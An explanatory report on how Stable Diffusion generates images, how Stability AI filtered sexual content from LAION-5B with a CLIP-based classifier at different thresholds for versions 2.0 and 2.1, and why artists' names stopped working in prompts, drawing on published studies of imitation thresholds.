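# Filtering sexual content and artist styles from Stable Diffusion's training data

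## How does Stable Diffusion work, and what was in its first training data?

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model, which generates a picture from a user's written description. Stability AI, a London start-up, released it to the public on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, stressed that, unlike generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E, Stable Diffusion came as a complete model that anyone with a good enough graphics card could run at home.

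Version 2.0 followed about three months later. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reported that it had a new text encoder and that some of Stability AI's choices were proving controversial. The company had used a classifier to remove sexual images from the training data, and users found that the names of living artists had largely stopped working in prompts. Because these changes arrived in one release, it is hard to tell what the model lost from the filtering alone. Separating their effects requires knowing what each part of the model does and what data version 1 was trained on.

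Stability AI developed version 1 with the company Runway and CompVis, a computer-vision group at the University of Munich that designed the model. Stability AI's later promise of robust filters on training data, made in *Stable Safety*, covers only versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI".

### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* gives "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars" as a sample prompt.

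The text encoder turns these words into a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or word fragment. Version 1 used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. OpenAI published the networks but not the training data. CompVis used the text network without training it further.

Stable Diffusion generates an image in compressed form, starting from random noise. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues observed that most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people don't perceive, and that earlier diffusion models spent much of their computation on it. To reduce this computation, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a small "latent" and can expand it again with little visible loss. In version 1 of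 Stable Diffusion, an image of 512 by 512 pixels, which takes 786,432 numbers to store, becomes a latent of 64 by 64 by 4, or 16,384 numbers.

The denoising network, a U-Net with about 860 million parameters, then estimates how much of the latent is noise. The software subtracts a little of that estimate and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. The prompt enters at every step through a mechanism called cross-attention:

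$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The model computes Q from each location in the current image, and K and V from the prompt's vectors. The length of the vectors being compared is d. The product of Q and K scores how relevant each word is to each location, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Each location therefore receives its own mixture of information from the prompt, as the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also stresses. For example, the vector for "horse" can dominate where a horse is starting to form.

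At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it. To strengthen the prompt's influence, the software multiplies the difference between the two estimates, by 7.5 in CompVis' sample code. After the last step, the autoencoder expands the latent into pixels in a single pass.

Of the three parts, only the U-Net learned from the captioned pictures that this report is about, which came from a public dataset. The Munich group trained the autoencoder beforehand, as a reusable component. Rombach and colleagues' original design trained the text encoder and the U-Net together, but Stable Diffusion uses a text encoder that OpenAI had already trained on unpublished data. A word in a prompt can therefore stop working because the relevant pictures were removed from the training data, or because the encoder has changed and now gives the word a different vector.

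### How the network learns a concept

In each training step the software takes a captioned picture, compresses it to a latent, and adds a random amount of random noise ε. The U-Net receives the noisy latent $z_t$, the noise level $t$ and the encoded caption $\tau(y)$, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the U-Net's parameters to reduce the average squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^{2}$$

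The U-Net learns what "horse" means from captioned pictures, without being given a definition. When the noise is heavy, a brown smear could be many things, and a caption containing "horse" makes some guesses about the clean image much more likely to be right than others. A network that uses the caption makes smaller errors, so over many examples the parameters come to link the vector for "horse" to manes, legs and fields. This requires both pictures of horses and captions that identify them. If a million horse pictures were all captioned "IMG_2041", the U-Net would learn to draw horses but not to draw them in response to the word "horse".

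The same mechanism probably explains why the model can draw an astronaut on a horse without having been trained on a picture of one. The U-Net receives the prompt as separate vectors, different regions of the image can weight those vectors differently, and the training images showed each element in other contexts. However, CompVis warned that version 1 did badly with prompts like "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", where the model has to attach each property to the right object. It also warned that faces and people in general might come out wrong.

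It also complicates attempts to remove a concept by removing pictures of it. The text encoder still produces a vector for the word, and the U-Net may have learned most of the visual features from other images, such as skin from portraits and beach photographs, and poses from sculpture.

### LAION-5B and the version 1 data

The pictures came from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for images with alt-text, the description a web page shows when an image cannot load. They downloaded the images and discarded tiny ones and those with fewer than five characters of text. They then used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its text, and dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28. This step removed around 90% of roughly 50 billion candidates and left 5.85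 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them with English text. LAION published the pairs as links and captions.

The captions were often poor. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledged that alt-text may be search-engine spam or incoherent lists of keywords, and that filtering with a small CLIP model had probably kept many weak image-text matches and discarded some good ones.

LAION also ran a classifier that scored every image from 0 to 1 for sexual content. It flagged 3% of the images as NSFW, or about 70 million in the English part if the rate was the same there. LAION tagged these images but left them in, partly to encourage research on dataset curation. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using the dataset in its existing form only for academic research.

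CompVis trained version 1 on the English part and then on narrower selections from it:

| Checkpoint | Starting point | Training steps | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | scratch | 237,000 at 256×256, then 194,000 at 512×512 | all English pairs, then 170 million high-resolution images |
| 1-2 | 1-1 | 515,000 | images of at least 512×512, aesthetic score above 5, watermark probability below 0.5 |
| 1-3 | 1-2 | 195,000 | as for 1-2, with 10% of captions dropped |
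| 1-4 | 1-2 | 225,000 | "aesthetics v2 5+", with 10% of captions dropped |

(Dropping captions gives the U-Net practice at the estimate without a prompt.)

The "aesthetic" score predicts how much people would like the look of a picture. For the first version of the predictor, LAION collected ratings from 0 to 10 for 4,000 images and fitted a linear model to predict the ratings from the images' CLIP vectors. With a second version, LAION found about 600 million English pairs that scored 5 or higher and 12 million that scored 6 or higher. The score is not designed to filter out nudity.

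LAION had an NSFW classifier that could have been used to filter out sexual images. When it built its first aesthetic subset, it dropped images that the classifier scored above 0.5 (the p_unsafe threshold). CompVis listed cut-offs for size, aesthetics and watermarks, but none for nudity. LAION described its second aesthetic subset too briefly to establish whether the old threshold carried over into the last stage of training. The first stage, however, used every English pair, and CompVis warned that the dataset contained adult material and was unfit for products without extra safety measures. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues state outright in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the makers of Stable Diffusion decided not to exclude the images that LAION had tagged.

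Schramowski and colleagues also retrieved, for each of 50 countries, the 100 pictures in the English data whose CLIP vectors were closest to the phrase "<country> body", as in "japanese body". On average, 22% of the pictures showed nudity, and for Japan over 90% did. They then gave Stable Diffusion the same phrases as prompts and generated 100 images for each country. On average, 35% of these images showed explicit nudity, and for Japan more than 75% did.

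These percentages describe only the images associated with one suggestive phrase. Across the whole dataset, LAION's classifier had flagged 3%. Sexual images were a small share of the data but a very large share of what it associated with certain words, so a user could get nudity without asking for it. Earlier work had already found pornography and ethnic stereotypes in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor, and a 2023 audit of LAION-5B found links to child sexual abuse material.

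### The safety checker

Version 1 came with a safety classifier that checked finished pictures. Stability AI's announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, says the classifier was "included by default in the overall software package". According to Hugging Face's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a change to the model's documentation on the site that hosted it, the classifier compared each output with a fixed set of NSFW concepts, which the developers hid to make it harder to reverse-engineer. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis explains that the software converts the image to a CLIP vector, measures its similarity to 17 stored vectors, and returns a black rectangle if any similarity exceeds its threshold. She had encountered the classifier when it blacked out a harmless picture of dolphins.

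A company that runs a model on its own servers can put every image through a check like this before the customer sees it. Once the weights are public, anyone who runs the model on their own computer can choose whether to use the check, because it is a separate program that doesn't change the weights. Boykis notes that the model people could download and run directly had no safety filter, and Stability AI advertised in its announcement that users could readily adjust the classifier's parameters. Schramowski and colleagues tested Lexica, a public website that generated images with Stable Diffusion, using examples they knew the checker would withhold. The site produced the images, apparently without restriction.

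Filtering the training data, as Stability AI did for version 2, is appealing because anything the U-Net never learned is missing from every copy of the weights, and users can't restore it by changing a setting.

### Changing a released model, and measuring it

But more training might bring it back. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a much smaller set of images, usually with the same objective. The four checkpoints above used the same procedure on a large scale, since each later one resumes from an earlier one. The encyclopedia article *Stable Diffusion* mentions fine-tuned versions for anime characters and medical imaging, and cautions that new images of low or mismatched resolution can degrade the whole model.

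LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix $W$, whereas LoRA freezes $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. The layer then computes with $W+BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix, which holds 589,824 numbers, a rank-4 correction requires learning only 6,144, about 1% as many. People can share the corrections as a small separate file and load them on top of the base model.

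Researchers mostly rely on four automatic tools to find out how any of these changes affects a model, and each tool makes different kinds of errors.

I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") is a test set of 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues took from Lexica's collection of real users' prompts. They searched the collection with 26 keywords covering seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Lexica matched the keywords to images, so the prompts often look innocent. Only 1.5% of them contained toxic language, yet version 1.4 produced inappropriate pictures 39% of the time. The prompts therefore reflect what led version 1 to produce such pictures, and a different model may produce them in response to other prompts. The overall score also combines nudity with six other categories, so a filter aimed only at sexual images could work well and barely change the score.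 The detectors also tend to flag too many images, with a false-positive rate that Schramowski and colleagues put at roughly 9%.

NudeNet is a detector that finds exposed body parts in images. Its counts depend heavily on which parts a researcher includes. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia and did not count otherwise provocative images, so their figures cannot be compared with those from a study that also counts breasts or buttocks. NudeNet also misses some exposed body parts and reports others that are not there, and a count of body parts cannot distinguish pornography from a life drawing.

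FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts every picture to a vector, and the formula compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real set (r) with those of the generated set (g):

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^{2}+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

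A lower FID is better, but the score depends on the real images used for comparison. These usually come from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, so a model might lose all ability to draw nudes or imitate a painter without its FID getting worse. FID can also differ from people's judgement. When Schramowski and colleagues steered version 1.4 away from unsafe concepts during generation, the FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting, but users rated the steered picture as good as the original or better in about 64% of comparisons.

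CLIPScore measures how well a picture fits its prompt by the similarity of their CLIP vectors. LAION used the same calculation to choose its data. The score has CLIP's weaknesses, so swapping a red cube and a blue sphere may hardly change it. Stable Diffusion version 1 encodes prompts with OpenAI's CLIP, so scoring with that same CLIP may give it an advantage over a model with a different encoder, even if people would see no difference.

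## What did Stability AI filter out for Stable Diffusion 2, and how did the filter work?

Stability AI trained version 2 from scratch on a new selection from LAION-5B. DeepFloyd, a team at the company, made an "aesthetic" subset, and Stability AI then removed adult images from it with LAION's NSFW classifier, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*. Training from scratch mattered because version 1's U-Net had already trained on sexual images, and filtering the data for further training would not have undone that.

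Stability AI filtered out only sexual images. LAION had a second classifier, Q16, for other inappropriate content such as violence, weapons and racism, which Schuhmann and colleagues kept separate from sexual content. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* acknowledges that LAION-5B also contains violent material, but it lists only the NSFW classifier as a remedy, and a partial one. Violent pictures presumably stayed in unless they also looked sexual.

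### Why remove sexual images?

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained on Discord, a chat service, why the company filtered out NSFW images: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, published by The Decoder, quotes the message. By his reasoning, the company had to exclude one or the other, and Meyer reported the same choice.

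The worry is that the U-Net can combine things it learned separately. A model that learned what children look like from family photographs, and what sex looks like from pornography, might produce sexual images of children even if its training data contained none. The developer of an open model can't prevent this with a safety checker, because users can switch the checker off. A model that has learned only one of the two should be much less able to produce the combination.

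In principle, removing either sexual images or images of children would work. Stability AI removed the sexual images, and researchers later tested removing the images of children instead. LAION's metadata probably made filtering sexual content easier, since every link came with a score for it but no comparable score for age.

When critics accused the company of censorship, Mostaque replied that people could fine-tune the model on sexual images if they wanted them. He added that nobody had given a comprehensible reason for publishing a model with both kinds of content. His first reply somewhat weakens his argument, because anyone who fine-tunes the model on pornography restores the dangerous combination. The filter makes that combination harder to produce and keeps it out of the copy most people download, but can't rule it out. Mostaque also argued that adding something to a trained model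 is much easier than removing it, which is a reason to filter before training.

### How the classifier scores a picture

The classifier takes as input an embedding of each image rather than its pixels. An embedding is a vector, here of 768 numbers, that summarises what the image shows. LAION computed the embeddings with the image encoder of ViT-L/14, a large CLIP network, and also used them for its image search engine. Processing all 5.85 billion images took about a week on 32 graphics processors.

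A much smaller network, Schuhmann's *CLIP based NSFW Detector* (2022), then turns the 768 numbers into the score. NVIDIA later adapted the detector for its data-cleaning software. In that code, *nemo_curator.models.nsfw*, the embedding passes through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units to a single output, which a final function converts to a number between 0 and 1. The network has about 214,000 weights, compared with 860 million in version 1's U-Net.

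LAION published the score, called "punsafe", with each link and caption. A developer filters the data by choosing a threshold and dropping every row with a higher score, without needing to look at the pictures again.

To train the small network, LAION needed examples of safe and unsafe images. Schuhmann and colleagues took most of them from the earlier LAION-400M dataset by searching for images whose CLIP embeddings lay close to keywords for five categories:

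| Category | Images | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | 369,507 | safe |
| drawing | 39,026 | safe |
| porn | 207,969 | unsafe |
| sexy | 37,914 | unsafe |
| hentai (sexual anime-style art) | 28,134 | unsafe |

Schuhmann notes that people had checked only some of these labels by hand. For the rest, a picture counted as "sexy" because CLIP placed it near the keywords for that category.

The "sexy" category probably caused some of the false positives in the filtering for version 2. If CLIP placed a swimsuit photograph near that category's keywords, the photograph became a training example of an unsafe image. A high score for a beach portrait was an error for Stability AI, which wanted to remove adult content, but the classifier may have been reproducing its labels correctly.

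There was no separate category for nudes in art. Schuhmann and colleagues added safe pictures from WikiArt, an online collection of paintings, to the "drawing" category. The classifier could learn from these to treat paintings as safe, but it had far more examples teaching it to treat naked bodies as unsafe. How it would classify a painted nude is therefore hard to predict.

LAION tested the classifier on a balanced set of 3,000 hand-labelled images, and it classified 96.1% of them correctly. Schuhmann and colleagues reported that an earlier version, which used a different image network instead of CLIP, caught 96.45% of the unsafe images and wrongly rejected 7.96% of the safe ones. The CLIP version must wrongly reject a smaller share of safe images from the ordinary web, because it flagged only about 3% of LAION-5B at a threshold of 0.5.

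Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Into the LAION's Den*, criticized the evaluation for using accuracy as its only measure of success and for not examining what the filter removed. Overall accuracy can't show whether the mistakes are spread evenly or fall mostly on one kind of picture, such as pictures of people.

Birhane and colleagues also ran a hate-speech detector on a sample of 12.8 million captions from the English data, which the NSFW classifier does not take as input. The detector rated 6.25% of captions as probably hateful where the image scored 0.5 or more for NSFW content, compared with 0.24% where the image scored lower. Filtering the images therefore also removes some abusive text. But they found extremely toxic captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, attached to inoffensive pictures. Lowering the threshold removes few of these, because the pictures get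 low scores.

### The settings for versions 2.0 and 2.1

LAION used a threshold of 0.5 for its own statistics and considered that conservative. For version 2.0, Stability AI set the threshold at 0.1, which its model card also calls "conservative". This setting could exclude a picture from the training data even if the classifier rated it almost nine times as likely to be safe as unsafe.

The model card gives no further reason for the choice, but a low threshold follows from Mostaque's argument, because removing one half of a dangerous combination only works if very little of that half gets through. Suppose the English part of LAION-5B contained 67 million sexual images, roughly the number that LAION's classifier flagged. A filter that missed 3.55% of them, as the earlier version did in its test, would leave about 2.4 million. That could be enough for a U-Net to learn from, and a lower threshold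 would catch some of those images.

Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December 2022, after complaints from users, and raised the threshold to 0.98. A higher threshold means a weaker filter, since a picture now has to score above 0.98 before it is removed. The company didn't train the model again from the beginning. It continued from the 2.0 weights, and Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the schedule for both versions:

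| Model | Starting point | Further steps at 0.1 | Further steps at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 base, 512×512 | scratch | 1,400,000 | none |
| 2.0, 768×768 | 2.0 base | 290,000 | none |
| 2.1 base, 512×512 | 2.0 base | none | 220,000 |
| 2.1, 768×768 | 2.0, 768×768 | 55,000 | 155,000 |

Stability AI trained the 2.0 base model for 550,000 steps on images of 256 by 256 pixels, then for 850,000 steps on images of 512 by 512. It also required an aesthetic score of at least 4.5, lower than the 5 that CompVis had used for the later stages of version 1.

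The larger 2.1 model was trained for 1.9 million steps, counting those inherited from earlier models, and only the last 155,000 (8%) used the weaker filter. For the 2.1 base model, the share was about 14%. Each step used 2,048 images, so 155,000 steps still amount to about 317 million images, counting repeats.

These settings are easy to get wrong because the documentation is inconsistent. The Hugging Face card and Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, a catalogue page for the larger model, both give the threshold as 0.98 when describing the training steps but as 0.1 when describing the training data. The passage with the 0.1 figure has the same wording as the card for version 2.0.

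### What a low threshold removes

The scores in this example are invented, and LAION's classifier might score real pictures of these kinds differently.

| Picture | Invented score | At 0.1 | At 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain landscape | 0.01 | kept | kept |
| portrait of a woman on a beach | 0.25 | dropped | kept |
| classical painting of a nude | 0.80 | dropped | kept |
| pornographic photograph | 0.995 | dropped | dropped |

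Both thresholds remove the pornographic photograph and keep the landscape. The choice of threshold affects only the portrait and the painting. At LAION's 0.5, the filter would keep the portrait and remove the painting.

The pattern should hold more widely if the classifier is good. It will give most pornography very high scores, so even a weak filter removes it. It will give very low scores to pictures of mountains, kitchens and teapots, which contain nothing that resembles its unsafe examples. The scores in between belong mostly to pictures that share some features with pornography, such as bare skin, a bed or a certain pose, and nearly all of those pictures have people in them. Lowering the threshold from 0.98 to 0.1 removes more pornography, including pictures that are hard to classify, but it also removes the harmless pictures with similar scores.

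How many of these pictures are harmless depends on how common sexual images are in the first place. About 40% of the classifier's training examples in the table above were unsafe, but only about 3% of LAION-5B appears to be. Suppose that a score $p$ is a correct probability for a collection in which 40% of the images are unsafe. For a collection with 3%, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from Bayes' rule:

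$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{0.03/0.97}{0.40/0.60}$$

On these assumptions, a picture with a score of 0.1 has about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, and one with a score of 0.5 has about a 4% chance. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would therefore remove more than twenty harmless pictures for each unsafe one. Even a picture with a score of 0.98 would have only about a 69% chance of being unsafe.

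This calculation is rough because small networks like this one often give scores that are too extreme, and the 3% is the classifier's own estimate. The exact numbers are less reliable than the general pattern, which is that when a filter looks for something rare, most pictures with low and middling scores are harmless.

### How many images did Stability AI lose?

There seems to be no published figure for the share of images that either threshold removes. LAION's announcement of the dataset, Beaumont's *LAION-5B: A New Era of Open Large-Scale Multi-Modal Datasets* (2022), includes shares only for a threshold of 0.5: 2.9% of the English images, 3.3% of those with captions in other languages, and 3% of those whose language the software could not identify. Beaumont mentioned that other thresholds would give a different trade-off between precision (the share of removed images that are unsafe)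 and recall (the share of unsafe images removed), but neither the announcement nor the classifier's README includes numbers for it. Birhane and colleagues later called for datasets to come with evaluations of what different thresholds filter out, so that developers could choose one to suit their purpose.

A threshold of 0.5 would remove 2.9% of the English images, so a threshold of 0.1 must remove at least that share, and a threshold of 0.98 can remove at most that share. These limits apply to the English data as a whole, but Stability AI started from an aesthetic subset, which could contain a larger or smaller proportion of high-scoring images.

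The best evidence that the filter removed many images of people is Stability AI's own admission, in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), that it had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset" and that users therefore had to work harder to get similar results when generating people. The company had little reason to exaggerate this, although it was promoting a new version meant to fix the problem. The model card's warning that faces and people might come out badly is much weaker evidence, because CompVis had given the same warning about version 1.

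If "dramatically" is accurate, most of the removed pictures of people probably scored between 0.1 and 0.5. Suppose a quarter of the images in the English data show people. Even if every image above 0.5 showed a person, filtering out all of them would remove less than 12% of the pictures of people. A much larger loss would have to come from images that LAION's own setting would have kept. This doesn't follow if the aesthetic subset had a far higher share of high-scoring images than the full dataset, which is possible.

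Stability AI also said the new dataset improved the model's pictures of architecture, interiors, wildlife and landscapes. The filter may have contributed, since pictures of these subjects would rarely score above 0.1. As the filter removed pictures of people, everything else made up a larger share of the training data.

The company said the 0.98 filter was less aggressive and produced fewer false positives, but still removed adult content. It almost certainly did produce fewer false positives, because raising the threshold can only return images to the dataset. The claim that it still removed adult content is harder to accept because the announcement gives no figures. Any sexual image that scored between 0.1 and 0.98 would have returned along with the beach portraits, and version 2.1 could learn from both during its last 155,000 or 220,000 training steps.

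## Why did artists' names stop working, and were artists' works ever removed?

Before version 2.0, "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" was one of the most popular additions to a prompt. Rutkowski paints fantasy scenes for games and had spoken out against AI copying individual styles on a mass scale. In version 2.0, the phrase no longer produced pictures that looked like his. Many users assumed that Stability AI had deleted his work, and some press coverage suggested a deliberate block. Artnet News, for example, wrote that the new version "prevents" people from generating pictures in the style of certain artists.

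Mostaque denied that the company had removed artists. According to Fortune (2022), he told The Verge that cleaning the training data explained only the loss of NSFW content, and that the model reproduced named styles and celebrities less well because of a change in how it encodes text. On Discord he identified the change as the move from OpenAI's CLIP to OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, which LAION had trained on its own public data with Stability AI's support. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," he wrote, according to The Decoder.

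The second half of that message is wrong if taken literally. Verma, Rassin and colleagues estimated in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) that LAION's data contained 213,000 images in Van Gogh's style. Mostaque presumably meant that LAION had fewer pictures by the contemporary artists users liked to name than OpenAI's data did, or worse captions for them. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because OpenAI hasn't published its data.

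Both versions' U-Nets were trained on LAION images, so a difference between OpenAI's data and LAION's can only have mattered through the text encoder.

### How a text encoder can supply a style

Each step of CLIP's training takes N captioned pictures, computes a vector for every picture and every caption, and adjusts the text and image networks together so that each picture's vector lies closer to its own caption than to the others. For the pictures, the loss is

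$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)\big|_{j=i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/T)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between picture i and caption j, and T is a number that controls how much near misses count, which OpenAI let the training adjust along with the networks. A second term does the same for the captions.

If a few hundred captions in OpenAI's data mentioned Rutkowski, and most of them accompanied paintings of knights and dragons under stormy skies, the text network would have to place his name near "fantasy painting" and "dragon" to match those captions to their pictures. It would probably also place his name near those of artists with similar styles. The network learns these associations before Stable Diffusion's training begins.

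The U-Net then trains on LAION's pictures, which may include very few with Rutkowski's name in the caption but many thousands of fantasy paintings with captions like "epic battle, oil on canvas". It learns to draw such paintings when it receives the vectors that the encoder produces for those captions. If a user later types Rutkowski's name, the encoder produces a vector close to those, and the U-Net draws a fantasy painting. The picture may closely resemble his work or only belong to the same genre, and a user who wanted an epic scene with a dragon might be happy with either.

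Changing the text encoder can stop an artist's name from working even if the training pictures stay the same. If LAION's captions attached Rutkowski's name to fewer paintings, or to less typical ones, OpenCLIP's vector for it might encode little more than the fact that it is a person's name. The U-Net would then have to learn his style from the pictures labelled with his name, and there might be too few of them.

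The text encoder matters much less when the training data has enough labelled pictures of an artist's work. Stability AI trained version 2's U-Net from scratch with OpenCLIP, so the U-Net could learn to associate a style with whatever vector OpenCLIP gave the artist's name, provided that the vector differed from those for other names. If Mostaque's explanation is right, version 2 should have kept Van Gogh's style and lost the styles of artists whose names appear in few captions.

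### Did Stability AI strip the names from the captions?

Soon after the release, The Algorithmic Bridge's newsletter article *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* said instead that Stability AI had kept the artists' pictures but deleted famous modern artists' names from the captions, both for OpenCLIP and for the image models. It added that every other artist people had been using, living or dead, was gone too. If so, the U-Net could still learn Rutkowski's style, but it would have no way to connect that style with his name.

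The article offers no source for the claim. It may be a garbled version of Mostaque's remark that LAION lacked artists, since users couldn't tell an encoder that never learned a name from one whose makers deleted it. In the passage on training data in Microsoft's copy of the version 2.1 model card, the developers describe filtering with the NSFW detector but don't mention editing captions. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because the card is inconsistent about the NSFW threshold.

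Mostaque had an obvious interest in denying that he had censored the model. But artists were angry with Stability AI, so he also had a reason to claim credit for protecting them, and he didn't. The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that the company wanted to avoid lawsuits. Deleting artists' names while continuing to train on their pictures would have been a poor way to do that, because the company would still have been copying the pictures.

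Both explanations predict that Rutkowski's name would stop working, so his widely cited case doesn't show which one is right. They make different predictions about artists whose names appear in many captions. If Stability AI had deleted artists' names, those names should have stopped working too.

Version 2.1 complicates Mostaque's explanation. It used the same OpenCLIP encoder as version 2.0, yet Stability AI announced that the new version "brings back many of the old prompts". The company credited more data, more training and less restrictive filtering. It didn't say whether those prompts included artists' names. If they did, the encoder can't have been the only reason the names stopped working.

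The filter for sexual content is a plausible second cause. Fantasy art and much of the older painting that people like to imitate contain many lightly dressed figures. At the 0.1 threshold, the filter probably removed a fair number of these pictures, leaving the U-Net with fewer labelled examples of particular artists' work. Mostaque's statement that the company had not removed artists' works is therefore true only in the sense that it did not remove works because artists had made them. There seems to be no count of the paintings that the filter removed.

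### How many pictures does a model need to imitate an artist?

Verma and colleagues looked for what they call the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures from which a model can recognizably reproduce an artist's style. Measuring it directly would mean training many models from scratch, each with a different number of pictures by the same artist. They estimate this would cost about $10 million for a single artist with 100,000 available pictures.

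Instead, they used existing models and compared artists who appeared in the training data more or less often. If the models generally fail to imitate artists with 50 pictures and generally succeed with artists who have 500, the threshold lies in between. They assembled separate sets of 400 classical and 400 modern artists, and tested Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1.

A caption can mention an artist when the picture isn't by that artist, so counting captions alone would be inaccurate. Verma and colleagues searched LAION's captions for each name, downloaded up to 100,000 of the matching pictures, compared them with up to ten reference images of the artist's work, and kept the ones that were similar enough. Across all their subjects, which also included celebrities and politicians, only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a name showed the right person or style. About a quarter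 of the pictures they tried to download were no longer available, so they scaled up the count to compensate.

They then generated 1,000 pictures per artist, 200 for each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". To score them, they needed a measure of style. They rejected FID and CLIPScore, since the networks behind these measures recognize everyday objects well but can't reliably tell two similar artists apart. They chose CSD, a network that other researchers had trained specifically to give pictures in the same style similar vectors. If $f$ is the vector that CSD computes, $G$ the set of generated pictures and $R$ the set of the artist's training pictures, the imitation score is

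$$S=\frac{1}{|G|\,|R|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{f(g)\cdot f(r)}{\lVert f(g)\rVert\,\lVert f(r)\rVert}$$

For version 1.1, classical artists with very few training pictures scored around 0.2, and the highest score was 0.76. Verma and colleagues sorted the artists by number of pictures and ran a standard algorithm that finds the points where the average of a sequence shifts. They took the first such point as the threshold:

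| Model | Text encoder | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.5 | OpenAI's CLIP | 112 pictures | 198 pictures |
| 2.1 | OpenCLIP | 185 pictures | 241 pictures |

They summarize the threshold as 200 to 600 pictures and conclude that models can't imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. That range fits their results for faces, where the thresholds ran from 234 to 527, better than their results for art, where three of the four figures in the table are at or below 200.

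To check the scores against human judgement, they asked one art expert to rate five generated pictures for each of 20 artists, half of them below the threshold. The expert's ratings correlated strongly with the automatic scores (rank correlation 0.91), and the threshold sorted 95% of the cases as the expert did. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. In the face experiment, which used 15 participants, the agreement was 82.5%.

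These results are strong evidence against the claim that Stability AI deleted artists' names wholesale. Verma and colleagues counted each artist's pictures by searching for the artist's name in LAION's original captions. If the company had deleted the names before training, these counts should not have predicted how well version 2.1 imitated each artist. They did, for both modern and classical artists, and version 2.1 could usually still imitate an artist with more than about 241 pictures. The study can't rule out that the company deleted the names of a small group of living artists, because a few missing names would hardly change the pattern across 400 artists.

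The evidence for Mostaque's explanation is less direct. Version 2.1 needed 65% more pictures than version 1 for classical artists and 22% more for modern ones, and Verma and colleagues suggest that the new encoder is the reason. To test this, they measured the threshold for politicians' faces in versions 1.1 to 1.5, which all use OpenAI's encoder, and found almost no difference. But those versions also all learned from the English part of LAION-5B, and the later ones started from the weights of the earlier ones. Their results would therefore be similar whether the encoder or the data made the difference.

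The counting method could also produce the gap. For version 2.1, the count covered all of LAION-5B, including pairs with non-English captions, although Stability AI trained the model only on pictures that had passed the aesthetic and NSFW filters. If a classical painter had 185 pictures in LAION-5B and 112 of them passed the filters, version 2.1 would have needed exactly as many pictures as version 1 did, and the difference in the table would have nothing to do with the encoder. The problem is smaller for version 1, because its first model trained on all the English pairs.

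The rise in the threshold from 198 to 241 pictures also seems too small to explain the range of complaints, since it would affect only modern artists whose picture counts fall between those numbers. One possible reason for the mismatch is that Verma and colleagues tested version 2.1, after Stability AI had relaxed the filter, whereas users were complaining about 2.0. Another is that an average over 400 artists may not reflect what happened to the handful whom users named constantly. A style can also become noticeably weaker without dropping below the threshold.

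If the encoder could often supply a style that the U-Net had hardly seen under the artist's name, some artists with very few labelled pictures should have had high scores in version 1. Verma and colleagues found such artists, but most of them turned out to have more pictures under another form of their name. For example, Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa", and Wilhelm von Kaulbach had 81 under his full name and another 978 under "Von Kaulbach".

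So labelled pictures seem to matter a great deal even with OpenAI's encoder. However, OpenAI and LAION both collected pictures from the web, so an artist who is common in one collection is probably common in the other. The number of an artist's pictures in LAION is therefore also a rough measure of how often the name appeared in CLIP's training data, and the study can't separate what the encoder learned from what the U-Net learned.

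Verma and colleagues also had to assume that the model learns equally well from each of an artist's pictures and that nothing else affects both the count and the score. They doubt the first assumption. Celebrities who mostly appear in group photographs were harder to imitate than expected from their counts, and they expect resolution, variety and caption quality to matter as well.

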